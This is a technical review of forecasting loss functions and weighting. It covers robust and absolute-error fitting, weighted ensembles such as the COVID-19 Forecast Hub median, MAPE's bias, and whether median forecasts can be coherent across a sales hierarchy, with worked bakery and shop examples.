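*Automatic robust estimation for exponential smoothing*, by Barrow, Kourentzes and colleagues, reports similar results from a larger test on 3,321 real series from the M3 competition, a consumer-goods manufacturer and Australian tourism. Fitting by absolute errors lowered the MAE by an average of 1.1% relative to maximum likelihood, which was not statistically significant. The pseudo-Huber loss, with a threshold chosen separately for each series on held-out data, lowered it by 1.4%, which was significant. Absolute-error fitting also reduced the average size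 of the bias by 3.2%, so it did not produce the low totals one would expect for skewed sales. However, most of these series are yearly, quarterly or monthly, and such aggregates tend to be much less skewed than a shop's daily sales.

Dielman's simulated errors are all symmetric, so the simulation can't show what happens when the mean and the median of the next outcome differ.

### Are the spikes errors or demand?

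Barrow and colleagues describe a disagreement over using absolute error in exponential smoothing. Gardner argued in a 2006 review that a model of level, trend and season should not respond to large errors caused by outliers. The objection to absolute error is that it targets the median, while exponential smoothing is meant to forecast the mean.

Suppose a shop's records show sales of 12 units on 90% of days and 60 on the rest. True sales average 12.4 units a day if a clerk mistyped 16 as 60 each time, and 16.8 if the 60s were real bulk orders.

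| Forecast | Units per day | Average miss if the clerk was wrong | Average miss if the orders are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.8 | 4.4 too high | 0 |
| Huber, $\delta = 4$ | 12.44 | 0.04 too high | 4.36 too low |
| Median | 12 | 0.4 too low | 4.8 too low |

The records are identical in both cases, so the choice of loss function can't determine which forecast is right. The forecaster has to look at till receipts or ask the staff. If the orders are real, 100 days of median forecasts add up to 1,200 units, but customers will buy 1,680. The high breakdown point is a drawback here, because the median stays at 12 even if bulk orders come on four days out of ten and average sales are 31.2.

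Even when the orders are real, an evaluator who scores by absolute error will prefer 12, since its MAE is 4.8 against 8.64 for the mean. This preference comes from the choice of target, not from robustness. Robustness is a sound argument for L1 only if the spikes are errors, or if the distribution is symmetric and both losses have the same target.

Some spikes are real but will not recur. Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, studied monthly sales of telephone extensions in which a price promotion had caused a large spike that continued into the next month. Conventional smoothing forecast the following five months with a mean squared error of 2,423, compared with 37 for a robust version. Ignoring the spike helped because no promotion followed in those five months. This is only one series and five forecasts, but it shows that forecasters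 need to consider whether similar spikes will occur in the forecast period, as well as whether past ones were genuine.

### Cleaning, modelling the spikes and fitting the tail

Gelper and colleagues clean the data during smoothing. They compare each new observation with its forecast, and if the gap exceeds twice the typical error, they replace the observation with the nearest value within that limit. With a forecast of 13 loaves and a typical error of 3, a record of 60 becomes 19. They estimate the typical error with a method that a few huge errors cannot inflate.

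That precaution matters because an outlier can distort the statistics used to detect it. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe five measurements in which a misplaced decimal point turned 6.31 into 63.1. The usual rule flags values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, but the wrong value inflated both the mean and the standard deviation, so it was only 1.79 standard deviations away. No value among five can be further away than that. The wrong value was 1,277.5 MADs from the median.

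Gelper and colleagues tested their data-cleaning method on 1,000 simulated series in which about 5% of the observations were some 20 units too high. Its mean squared error was 2.21, compared with 32.26 for conventional smoothing. On clean series, its error was slightly higher than that of conventional smoothing, at 1.86 compared with 1.76. They included no outliers in the test period because they considered outliers unpredictable. If such spikes were real and continued at the same rate, they would raise average sales by about one unit, and forecasts from cleaned data would miss that increase. Cleaning also slows the response to a lasting change in the level of sales, because the first few observations after the change look like outliers.

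Modelling the spikes keeps the sales that cleaning removes. If the shop knows its promotion dates, it can add an input that marks them, so the model learns separate levels for ordinary and promotion days. If it knows only how often bulk orders come, it can estimate the ordinary level from cleaned data and add the average extra from bulk orders. With an ordinary level of 12 units and a 10% chance of 48 more, the mean is 16.8.

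A forecaster with too little information to model the spikes separately can fit a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme outcomes are more likely than under a normal distribution, and report its mean. Suppose a quarter of daily sales are below 10 units and a quarter above 20, and the forecaster assumes a lognormal distribution. The median is then 14.1, $\sigma$ is $\ln(20/10)/1.349 = 0.51$, and the mean is $14.1 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = 16.1$. A few extreme records barely change the quartiles or the mean estimated from them, but that estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail. If sales followed this lognormal on 95% of days and were 100 units on the rest, the quartiles would be only slightly higher, but the mean would be 20.3. Comparing the fitted mean with average sales over a long period of verified records can reveal this kind of error.

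## Setting weights for series, levels and forecasters

Robust methods automatically limit the influence of extreme values. Forecasters can also control influence directly by multiplying each error by a weight. Some weights don't affect the forecasts, some change which errors the model reduces first, and some change the target.

### Separate models

Suppose a bakery fits a separate model for each product and considers errors on birthday cakes ten times as serious as errors on bread. It minimises

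$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}|Y_i - x_i|,$$

with a weight of 10 for cakes and 1 for bread. Each forecast $x_i$ appears in only one term, so the sum is smallest when every term is. The slope of term $i$ is $w_i\,(2F_i(x_i)-1)$, which is zero at the median of series $i$ for any positive weight. The weights therefore make no difference. The same argument for squared error always leads to the mean.

Weights on individual days affect the forecast, as they did for the Saturday whose weather matched tomorrow's, because all the days' errors depend on that one forecast. Weights on series affect the forecasts only if something links the series, such as shared parameters or the requirement that forecasts add up. Series weights can also change an evaluator's ranking of two methods, because real methods miss the median by different amounts on different series.

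### One parameter for two shops

Many retailers fit one model to thousands of series. In the simplest version, a chain forecasts next week's sales at each shop as this week's sales times a growth factor $g$ that all shops share. Suppose sales rose from 100 to 120 loaves at a large shop, a factor of 1.2, and fell from 50 to 45 at a small one, a factor of 0.9. With weights $w_L$ and $w_S$, the sum of absolute errors is

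$$w_L|120-100g| + w_S|45-50g| = 100\,w_L|1.2-g| + 50\,w_S|0.9-g|.$$

The best $g$ under absolute error is the weighted median of 1.2 and 0.9, with weights $100w_L$ and $50w_S$. Under squared error, it is their weighted mean, with weights $100^2w_L$ and $50^2w_S$. In the table, the large shop's weight, $w_L$, is always 1.

| Weight of the small shop | Best factor, absolute error | Best factor, squared error |
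|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.14 |
| 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.103 |
| 2 | anything from 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.10 |
| 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.097 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

Under absolute error, the factor stays at 1.2 until the small shop's weight reaches 2, then drops to 0.9, which lowers the large shop's next forecast from 144 loaves to 108. Under squared error, the factor falls gradually as that weight increases. With hundreds of shops, the factor under absolute error moves in small steps from one shop's ratio to the next, unless the ratios fall into two groups with a gap between them. Refitting with slightly different weights will show whether a forecast is near a large jump.

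### Removing the effect of size

With equal weights, the large shop has twice the influence of the small one under absolute error and four times the influence under squared error, only because it sells more. A forecaster who doesn't want this can divide each series' errors by a typical size for that series. MASE does so with $Q_i$, the average absolute change from one period to the next in the training data. Averaged over $N$ series, it is

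$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{Q_i},$$

which is a weighted MAE with weights proportional to $1/Q_i$. The weighted mean absolute percentage error (wMAPE, or WAPE) divides the sum of absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes:

$$\text{wMAPE} = \frac{\sum_t |y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}.$$

*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* describes both as "just scaled MAEs". But how an evaluator averages wMAPE over series makes a large difference. Suppose one product sells 100 units a day, with an MAE of 20 and a $Q$ of 25. Another sells one unit a day, with an MAE of 0.9 and a $Q$ of 1. The table shows what happens if a better model cuts the slow seller's MAE to 0.6.

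| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| wMAPE of both products pooled | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Average of the two products' wMAPEs | 55% | 40% |
| Average MASE | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Pooling gives every unit of error the same weight, so the fast seller accounts for nearly the whole score. That suits a warehouse manager who has to move the units, while the other two measures suit someone who wants a method that works on every product.

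The same choice arises in training, often unnoticed. Large pre-trained forecasting models usually rescale each series by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread, $b$. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* proves that converting the forecasts back to the original scale before computing the loss multiplies each series' gradient by $b$ under absolute error or pinball loss and by $b^2$ under squared error. A series with ten times the spread then has 10 or 100 times the influence on training. Of the 21 models whose practice the researchers could establish, 14, including TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5, compute the loss on the original scale, and seven, including Chronos-2 and Toto-2.0, compute it on the rescaled values.

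In a simulation with three wave-shaped series and squared error, the model learned the largest series 50 times faster than the smallest. Computing the loss on rescaled values removed this difference. The researchers also trained four model designs with each loss, and the rescaled loss gave a lower MASE in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on one benchmark collection and 21.9% on another. Some of that gain comes from matching the training weights to the metric, since MASE also removes the effect of a series' size. A company that cares about total units might see a smaller gain or none.

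Weights cannot make up for cases that the training data lack. A decision tree forecasts from past outcomes in each of its groups, so it can't forecast far above the largest values it has learned from. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) reports this failure in a tree model that learned from individual series and then forecast their total. On the M5 data, the total was 488 times the model's ceiling under absolute error and 272 times under squared error, and the percentage errors were 99.8% and 99.7%. Changing the loss did not help, but dividing each series by its own level before fitting worked, as did adding weighted rows for the total to the training data.

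### Giving reliable data more weight

When several series share a parameter $x$, its estimate should depend less on the noisier ones. The right weights follow from the distribution of the errors. If the errors of series $i$ are normal with variance $\sigma_i^2$, maximising the likelihood means minimising $\sum_i (y_i-x)^2/\sigma_i^2$, up to a constant factor. If they follow the Laplace distribution with scale $b_i$, it means minimising $\sum_i |y_i-x|/b_i$, where $b_i$ is the expected absolute error. Squared errors are therefore weighted by the inverse of the variance, and absolute errors by the inverse of the mean absolute error. A series with errors five times as large as another's gets 1/25 of the other's weight under squared error but 1/5 under absolute error.

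The rule for absolute error doesn't depend on the Laplace distribution. The variance of a weighted median is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{4\left(\sum_i w_i f_i\right)^2},$$

where $f_i$ is the density of series $i$ at the median that all the series share. This is smallest when $w_i$ is proportional to $f_i$. If the errors differ only in spread, a series with five times the spread has one fifth of the density, so the weights are again inverse to the typical size of the error. Using inverse variances with absolute errors is a common slip, and it gives the quiet series too much influence.

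Forecasters have to estimate these weights, often from short records. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) combines the published M5 forecasts of 50 teams, and one of the methods it compares sets each team's weight from its error variance over 21 days. Even if two teams were equally good, with independent normal errors, these estimates would differ by a factor of more than 2.1 about one time in ten.

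### Sales value and levels of a hierarchy

A retailer may care more about expensive products. In M5, each series' weight was its share of dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data, divided by 12, the number of levels in the hierarchy. Makridakis and colleagues gave each level the same total weight because dollar sales add up to the same amount at every level and M5 did not focus on a particular decision.

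Weighting every level equally can put most of the weight on a few aggregated series. The nine most aggregated levels contain 154 of the 42,840 series but had 75% of the weight. The single series for Walmart's total sales had as much weight as all 30,490 product-store series combined.

This concentration made the ranking less reliable. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) split the bottom series into two random halves 76 times, aggregated each half into its own hierarchy, and compared how the two halves ranked the same submissions. For the top 50 submissions, the rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.88 with wMAPE, 0.70 with MASE or RMSSE, and 0.56 with M5's own measure, which weights RMSSE by dollar sales. For the top five, the correlation with M5's measure was 0.29.

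Giving every series equal weight when averaging the unweighted measures raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 1, but the aggregated series then had almost no influence. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest price-weighted MAE, which measures error in dollars, as a reasonable compromise. Its correlations were 0.66 for the top 50 and 0.60 for the top five, so an organisation using value weights to choose a supplier should treat small differences between the leaders as uncertain.

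Level weights can also go into training. Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, trained a model that forecasts only the bottom series but pays for squared errors at every level. They divided each squared error by the number of bottom series in that aggregate and by the number of levels. For two branches with forecast errors $e_N$ and $e_S$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(e_N+e_S)^2}{4} + \frac{e_N^2}{2} + \frac{e_S^2}{2}\right],$$

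and its slope with respect to North's forecast is $0.75e_N + 0.25e_S$. If both forecasts are four cakes too high, the slope is 4, the same as for ordinary squared error. If North is four too high and South four too low, it is only 2, because the errors cancel in the total.

On M5, this loss lowered the RMSE over all series by 13% and the MAE by 5%, relative to ordinary squared error. The gains depended on the choice of levels. Training on a randomly generated hierarchy gave an RMSE 5% worse than ordinary squared error, and adding weekly, monthly and yearly totals made it 33% worse. At the online retailer bol, the loss improved product forecasts by 1–2% in RMSE and about 10% in MAE over the company's existing loss, though the existing loss was better for products selling more than 100 units a week.

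With squared errors, the level weights only affect how an imperfect model balances errors at different levels. If a model forecast the mean of every bottom series, summing those means would give the mean of every total, so the model would be best for any weights. Medians do not add up in this way, so with absolute errors the level weights would change even the ideal forecasts.

### Combining several forecasters

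Weights also apply when several forecasters predict the same quantity. If forecaster $m$ predicts $q_m$ and has weight $w_m$, the value of $x$ that minimises $\sum_m w_m|q_m - x|$ is the weighted median of the forecasts. Minimising the weighted sum of squared distances instead gives the weighted mean. Suppose five teams forecast a state's deaths from a disease next week as 210, 230, 240, 260 and 2,400, the last because of a software error. With equal weights, the median is 240 and the mean is 668.

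From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the combined forecast in its official communications. Teams submitted quantiles of their predictive distributions, and the Hub combined them separately at each quantile level. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* that the Hub switched from means to medians in July 2020 because a few extreme submissions sometimes badly distorted the mean.

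They also tested weights based on past performance. They scored each team by its average pinball loss, relative to a baseline that repeats the latest value, and converted the relative score $r_m$ into a weight:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_k e^{-\theta r_k}}.$$

If $\theta$ is zero, all teams have equal weight, and as $\theta$ grows, the best teams gain weight. Each week the researchers chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks, using the top ten teams. For example, three teams with relative scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 have weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 at $\theta=2$. No team has more than half the weight, so the weighted median is the middle forecast. Above about $\theta=2.4$, the best team has more than half the weight, and the weighted median is that team's forecast, whatever the other two predict.

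During development, up to April 2021, the weighted median beat the equally weighted one for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the method and tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. It was still better for deaths, where a few teams were consistently good. For cases it was much worse, and its average score was about 2,387 weekly cases higher than the equally weighted median's. One reason was that the only team to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave in July 2021 gained a high weight, then kept predicting growth as the wave subsided.

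From January 2022 the Hub capped each team's weight at 0.3. This prevented any one team from determining the weighted median alone, although two teams that agreed still could. Ray and colleagues had found that caps of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best for cases, but they tested the caps on data they had already seen.

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared the options for 32 countries, weighting each team by the inverse of its relative score. The figures are scores relative to a baseline that repeats the latest value, so lower is better.

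| Forecast | Mean, equal weights | Mean, weighted | Median, equal weights | Median, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting made the mean much more accurate for deaths one week ahead, where some submissions were very poor. It did not improve the median in any of these four cases, and made it worse four weeks ahead. Using the median instead of the mean affected accuracy more than the choice of weights did.

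Results for influenza are similar. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) applied the Hub's weighting method, with the cap of 0.3, to forecasts of US hospital admissions in three seasons. They tried weighted means and medians, with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. Counting national and state forecasts separately, the weighted versions beat the equally weighted median in 23 of 36 comparisons. But in the 2022–23 season, the national weighted means scored 2.3 to 3.6 times as badly as that median.

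The weighted median based on two weeks was better than the equally weighted median in four of six comparisons, but 2% and 10% worse in the other two. The best method differed by season, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the equally weighted median may be preferable until one weighting method performs best more consistently.

The median also has a drawback when a few teams forecast a surge and most do not, because it then lies below the mean of their forecasts. Ray and colleagues found that the median ensembles were generally lower than the mean ensembles, and that their case forecasts tended to be too low. A health department that wants early warning of a surge should look at the individual forecasts as well as the combined one.

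### Weights that depend on the outcome

All the weights so far are known before the outcome. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is different. It divides each error by the outcome, so a miss of five units has ten times the weight if sales turn out to be 10 than if they turn out to be 100. For a positive quantity with density $f$, the expected percentage error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|Y-x|}{Y} = \int |y-x|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

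Dividing $f(y)/y$ by its total area gives a new density that puts more weight on small outcomes. The integral is proportional to the expected absolute error under this new density, so the best forecast is the median of that density. For Gamma(2,1), $f(y)=ye^{-y}$, so $f(y)/y$ is $e^{-y}$, the density of the exponential distribution. Its median is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

| Forecast for Gamma(2,1) | Expected percentage error | Chance that the outcome is higher |
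|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.693 (best under MAPE) | 69% | 85% |
| 1.678 (median) | 105% | 50% |
| 2 (mean) | 127% | 41% |

A shop that stocked 0.693 would hold about a third of average demand. Under MAPE, even a forecast of zero beats both the median and the mean. For a lognormal quantity, the best forecast under MAPE is $e^{\mu-\sigma^2}$. At $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ this is 0.37, while the median is 1 and the mean is 1.65.

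*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) shows that fitting a model to a sample by MAPE is the same as fitting it by absolute error with weights $1/|y|$, so any program for least absolute deviations that accepts weights can do it. For the five Saturdays with sales of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 38 loaves, the weights are 0.100, 0.083, 0.067, 0.050 and 0.026. The running total of the weights passes half their sum at 12 loaves, so 12 is the best constant forecast under MAPE, whereas the unweighted median is 15.

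Outcomes at or near zero can make the expected percentage error infinite. De Myttenaere and colleagues prove that this happens for every nonzero forecast if an outcome of zero has positive probability. Even without exact zeros, the expectation is infinite if the probability of an outcome below $\varepsilon$ shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but finite if it shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$.

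Evaluators often avoid the division by zero by leaving out periods with no sales, which again makes the weights depend on the outcome. For a product with Poisson sales averaging 0.5 units a day, the forecast that minimizes MAPE over the days with sales is one unit, twice the mean over all days, although the median over all days is zero.

Weights that grow with the outcome push the forecast up instead. If an evaluator multiplies each day's absolute error by that day's actual sales, the best forecast for Gamma(2,1) sales is 2.67, above the mean of 2. M5's value weights avoided this problem because the organisers computed them from sales before the test period.

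*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) notes that the wMAPE is less sensitive to zeros because it divides total error by total sales. Its denominator still contains the outcomes being forecast, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the MAE does only on data already observed. For independent Gamma(2,1) sales, the constant forecast that minimizes the expected wMAPE of a single series is 0.69 for a one-day test, about 1.55 for seven days and about 1.65 for 28 days, which is close to the median of 1.68. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a related measure that divides by the mean of the series' training period. That mean is fixed before the test begins, so the best forecast is exactly the median for a test period of any length.

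## Deciding whether median forecasts should add up

The mean of a total always equals the sum of the means of its parts, however the parts move together, but medians usually don't add up this way. In *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, Kolassa examines medians in a hierarchy of two bottom series and their total. Each bottom series follows the Gamma(2,1) distribution, with a median of 1.678 and a mean of 2. Kolassa made the two series dependent using a copula, a function that describes the dependence between series separately from the distribution of each one.

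| Correlation between the two series | Sum of the two medians | Median of the total | Mean of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.655 | 3.356 | 3.828 | 4 |
| 0 (independent) | 3.356 | 3.672 | 4 |
| 0.784 | 3.356 | 3.420 | 4 |

Each series has a long right tail, which puts its median 0.322 below its mean, so the two medians sum to 0.644 less than the total's mean of 4. The total is less skewed than its parts, because a high value of one series often coincides with an ordinary value of the other. If the series are independent, the total's median is only 0.328 below its mean. Negative correlation offsets high values with low ones and narrows the gap between the total's median and mean further. With strong positive correlation, the high values coincide, so the total stays almost as skewed as its parts and its median is close to the sum of their medians.

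### When medians do add up

Medians add up whenever the median of every series, including the total, equals its mean, as in a joint normal distribution. Kolassa treats symmetric distributions in general as another case where medians add up, which is correct if the series are independent. But symmetry of each series is not enough by itself. Suppose two shops sell either 30 and 20 units, or 20 and 30, or 10 and 10, with equal probability. Each shop's sales are symmetric around a median of 20, so the medians sum to 40. But total sales are 50 two times out of three, so the median of the total is 50.

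Medians of skewed series also add up if the series always stand at the same percentile of their own distributions (comonotonicity). If a hot day that puts one ice-cream kiosk at its 70th percentile of sales puts every other kiosk at its own 70th, and the same holds at every other percentile, then all the kiosks reach their medians on the same days, and the total's median is the sum of theirs. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, show that for continuous distributions this is the only case in which quantiles add up at every level. In all other cases, a forecaster who publishes quantiles that add up at every level must misstate at least one of them, which raises its expected pinball loss.

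The gap can be very large for high quantiles. Hu and Kang forecast quarterly trips in Australia for 76 regions and the whole country. The regional 95% quantiles added up to about 3.2 million trips more than the national 95% quantile, a typical gap of 160% of the width of the national 90% interval. The gap at the median was zero, but only because they assumed normal distributions, and daily sales of single products are far from normal.

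### The dispute over scoring

Forecasters who work with hierarchies disagree about what this means for evaluation. Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Hierarchical Forecasts*, give practical advice on comparing series of different sizes, handling intermittent series, and evaluating forecasts that serve several decisions at once. According to Kolassa, one of their recommendations allows coherent forecasts to be scored with absolute measures such as the MAE, wMAPE or MASE, but not with the MAPE.

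Kolassa objects that few people with any statistical training would require 95% quantiles to add up. The median is the 50% quantile, so there is no more reason to require it of medians. Requiring forecasts to be coherent usually conflicts with scoring them by absolute error. Squared error avoids the conflict because it rewards means, which add up. Kolassa therefore recommends MSE or RMSE for coherent forecasts, and accepts the MAE and MASE only where the predictive distributions are symmetric.

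The restriction to squared error is slightly too narrow. The mean also minimizes the expected value of the other Bregman losses, so the Poisson deviance, a common loss for counts, suits coherent forecasts equally well.

Later work accepts that quantiles do not add up but still values coherence. In their 2024 review, Athanasopoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues call coherence "a desirable condition". Hu and Kang cite that review and Kolassa on the conflict between adding up and reporting the best quantiles. They also describe a 2026 working paper by Ho-Nguyen, Athanasopoulos and others, which requires the joint predictive distribution to be coherent and adjusts it to perform well under pinball loss, but does not require the quantiles taken from it to add up. A 2021 method by Han and colleagues instead penalises quantile forecasts for not adding up, trading some accuracy for consistency.

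Both sides' cases depend on whether medians add up, which coherent forecasts score best under absolute error, and how far those forecasts are from the means.

### The coherent forecast with the least expected absolute error

This is problem (c). Coherent forecasts are fully determined by the bottom forecasts $b_1, \ldots, b_m$, since the forecast for series $i$ is $x_i = \sum_j S_{ij} b_j$. The forecaster minimises

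$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl|Y_i - \sum_j S_{ij} b_j\Bigr|.$$

Raising $b_j$ by a small amount raises the forecast for series $j$ and for every total that contains it by the same amount, and leaves all other forecasts alone. Each affected term changes at the rate $w_i(2F_i(x_i)-1)$, the slope of expected absolute error. At the minimum these rates cancel, so for every bottom series $j$

$$\sum_{i\,:\,S_{ij}=1} w_i\,\bigl(2F_i(x_i)-1\bigr) = 0.$$

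The sum runs over series $j$ itself and all totals containing it. The objective is convex, so any solution of these equations is a minimum. If the separate medians add up, every term is zero and they are the solution. Otherwise some forecasts must lie above their medians and others below.

For two independent Gamma(2,1) series with equal weights, both branches have the same forecast $x$ and the condition becomes $F_1(x) + F_{\text{total}}(2x) = 1$. With $F_1(x) = 1-(1+x)e^{-x}$ and $F_{\text{total}}(t) = 1-(1+t+t^2/2+t^3/6)\,e^{-t}$, a numerical search gives $x = 1.770$ and a total of 3.540. The branches are at their 52.8th percentile and the total is at its 47.2nd. Here is how this solution compares with the alternatives, with errors summed over the three series:

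| Forecasts (branch, branch, total) | Add up? | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate medians: 1.678, 1.678, 3.672 | No | 3.644 | 8.31 |
| Solution of problem (c): 1.770, 1.770, 3.540 | Yes | 3.653 | 8.32 |
| Branch medians and their sum: 1.678, 1.678, 3.356 | Yes | 3.666 | 8.62 |
| Means: 2, 2, 4 | Yes | 3.728 | 8.00 |

Requiring these forecasts to add up raises their absolute error by only 0.2%. But scoring coherent forecasts by MAE ranks the means last, 2% behind the best set, and favors a total that is 11.5% too low on average. If managers read the total as expected demand, Kolassa's objection is right. If they lose one unit of money for every unit of error at each level, and their plans must add up, 3.540 is the correct total and minimizing squared error would give them the wrong one.

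### More weight on the total, or more products under it

Giving the total a larger weight moves it towards its own median, and the branches have to follow:

| Weight of the total (each branch has 1) | Branch forecast | Total forecast | Branch percentile | Total percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.678 | 3.356 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 1.770 | 3.540 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 1.812 | 3.624 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
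| 10 | 1.825 | 3.651 | 54.5 | 49.6 |
| Without limit | 1.836 | 3.672 | 54.8 | 50.0 |

In this small hierarchy the weights move the total by less than a tenth. In larger ones they matter much more. Suppose a shop sells 100 products, each with independent Gamma(2,1) sales, so expected total sales are 200. The total appears in the condition for every product, because raising any one product's forecast raises the total's forecast too. The best coherent forecasts under three ways of averaging absolute errors are these:

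| Averaging | Forecast per product | Forecast of the total | Chance that total sales are higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, equal weight for all 101 series | 1.967 | 196.7 | 58% |
| MASE, equal weight for all 101 series | 1.807 | 180.7 | 92% |
| MASE, equal weight for the product level and the total | 1.993 | 199.3 | 51% |

MASE divides each error by the series' typical change, which is about ten times larger for the total than for a product. Averaging MASE over all series therefore gives the total little influence, and the best forecast of the total is almost certain to be too low. This strongly supports Kolassa, because averaging a scaled error over all series is natural. Giving each level equal weight removes nearly all of the bias, but the best forecasts are then almost the means, so the evaluator could have used squared error instead. The products in this example are independent. If a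 common cause such as the weather moves them all, the total stays skewed, and even a heavy weight on it leaves the best forecast below the mean.

### When someone has already fixed the total

Sometimes the total is decided rather than forecast, as when a head office sets a budget and asks for forecasts by shop that add up to it. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (West, 2020) solves this case. At the solution, the weighted slope, $w_i(2F_i(x_i)-1)$, is the same for every part. If the weights are equal, each part's forecast is at the same percentile of its own distribution.

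Suppose two products have exponentially distributed sales with means of 10 and 30 units, and the budget is 50. The medians, 6.9 and 20.8, add up to only 27.7. Forecasting both products at their 71st percentile gives 12.5 and 37.5, which add up to 50. For exponential sales, this method always scales the means to fit the budget. If the required percentile is close to 0 or 100, the budget is barely compatible with the predictive distribution, and West suggests questioning the budget in that case.

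When the total is fixed, dependence between the parts doesn't affect the best forecasts, since the condition uses only each part's own distribution, but it does affect the risk. In West's example with two lognormal series and a total fixed far below its expected value, changing the correlation from −0.7 to 0.7 left the best forecasts the same but raised the 95th percentile of the average absolute error from 6.9 to 7.9. When the total is a forecast, dependence also affects the best forecasts, because it shapes $F_{\text{total}}$.

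Hu and Kang solve the same kind of problem with unequal costs. Two stores have expected sales of 40 and 60 units but only 85 units to share. A leftover unit costs 1 at either store, while a missing unit costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second. The best split is 51.1 and 33.9 units, with an expected cost of 91.1. This stocks the first store at the 75th percentile of its sales and makes the second almost certain to sell out. Subtracting 7.5 from each mean gives 32.5 and 52.5, which also add up to 85 but cost 123.2, or 35% more. If the second store's sales were more variable instead of the first's, with the same means, the best split would be 45.9 and 39.1, so a rule that uses only the means cannot find the best split in both cases.

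### Computing the forecasts from simulated outcomes

Few real hierarchies have formulas for $F_i$. Forecasters usually have simulated draws instead. Each draw contains an outcome for every bottom series, and the totals are sums of those outcomes. The average absolute error over the draws then replaces the expected absolute error. The five draws below illustrate this for a bakery with two branches.

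| Draw | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The medians are 1 for North, 1 for South and 3 for the total. Forecasting 1 for each branch gives a total of 2, and the absolute errors add up to 6 for North, 6 for South and 8 for the total, or 20 in all. Raising North by one unit moves it away from three draws and towards two, which adds 1 to the sum. It also moves the total away from one draw and towards four, which subtracts 3. The new sum is 18, the lowest possible for a coherent forecast. Raising South instead, or raising each branch by half a unit, also gives 18. Such ties are common with few draws and rarer with many.

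The same problem is a least-absolute-deviations regression without an intercept. Each draw of each series is one row of data, with the simulated value as the outcome and that series' row of the summing matrix as the inputs: (1, 0) for North, (0, 1) for South and (1, 1) for the total. The fitted coefficients are the bottom forecasts, so a least-absolute-deviations program that accepts weights can solve problem (c) directly. If 76 of 85 series are at the bottom, a regression on 1,000 draws has 85,000 rows and 76 coefficients, which an interior-point solver can handle.

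Adjusting one branch at a time can get stuck, though it looks simpler. In the bakery example, give the total a weight of 10 and start from 0 for North and 3 for South. Changing either branch alone moves the total away from its median and makes the weighted sum worse. Moving one unit from South to North keeps the total at 3 and reduces the weighted sum by 4, but this requires changing both forecasts at once.

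The draws must describe outcomes, not averages. Novak, McGarvie and Etchegaray Garcia (2017), in *A Bayesian Model for Forecasting Hierarchically Structured Time Series*, simulate coherent sets of values and choose the set with the least expected loss. The user can pick the loss and weight each series, for example to favour IBM's total revenue, which its chief executive uses. This is close to problem (c), but the draws describe uncertainty about the mean of each series, and the model makes that uncertainty symmetric. Switching from squared to absolute error with equal weights would therefore leave the ideal forecasts at the means, even for highly skewed sales. Choosing among the draws is also a rough search, since with many series no single draw is likely to be good for all of them.

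### Where the joint distribution comes from

A joint predictive distribution requires a distribution for each bottom series and a description of how the series move together, which forecasters often lack. Assuming the series are independent is easy, but it can give the wrong median for the total. If the two Gamma series have a correlation of 0.784, a forecaster who assumes independence will put the total's median at 3.672 when it is 3.420.

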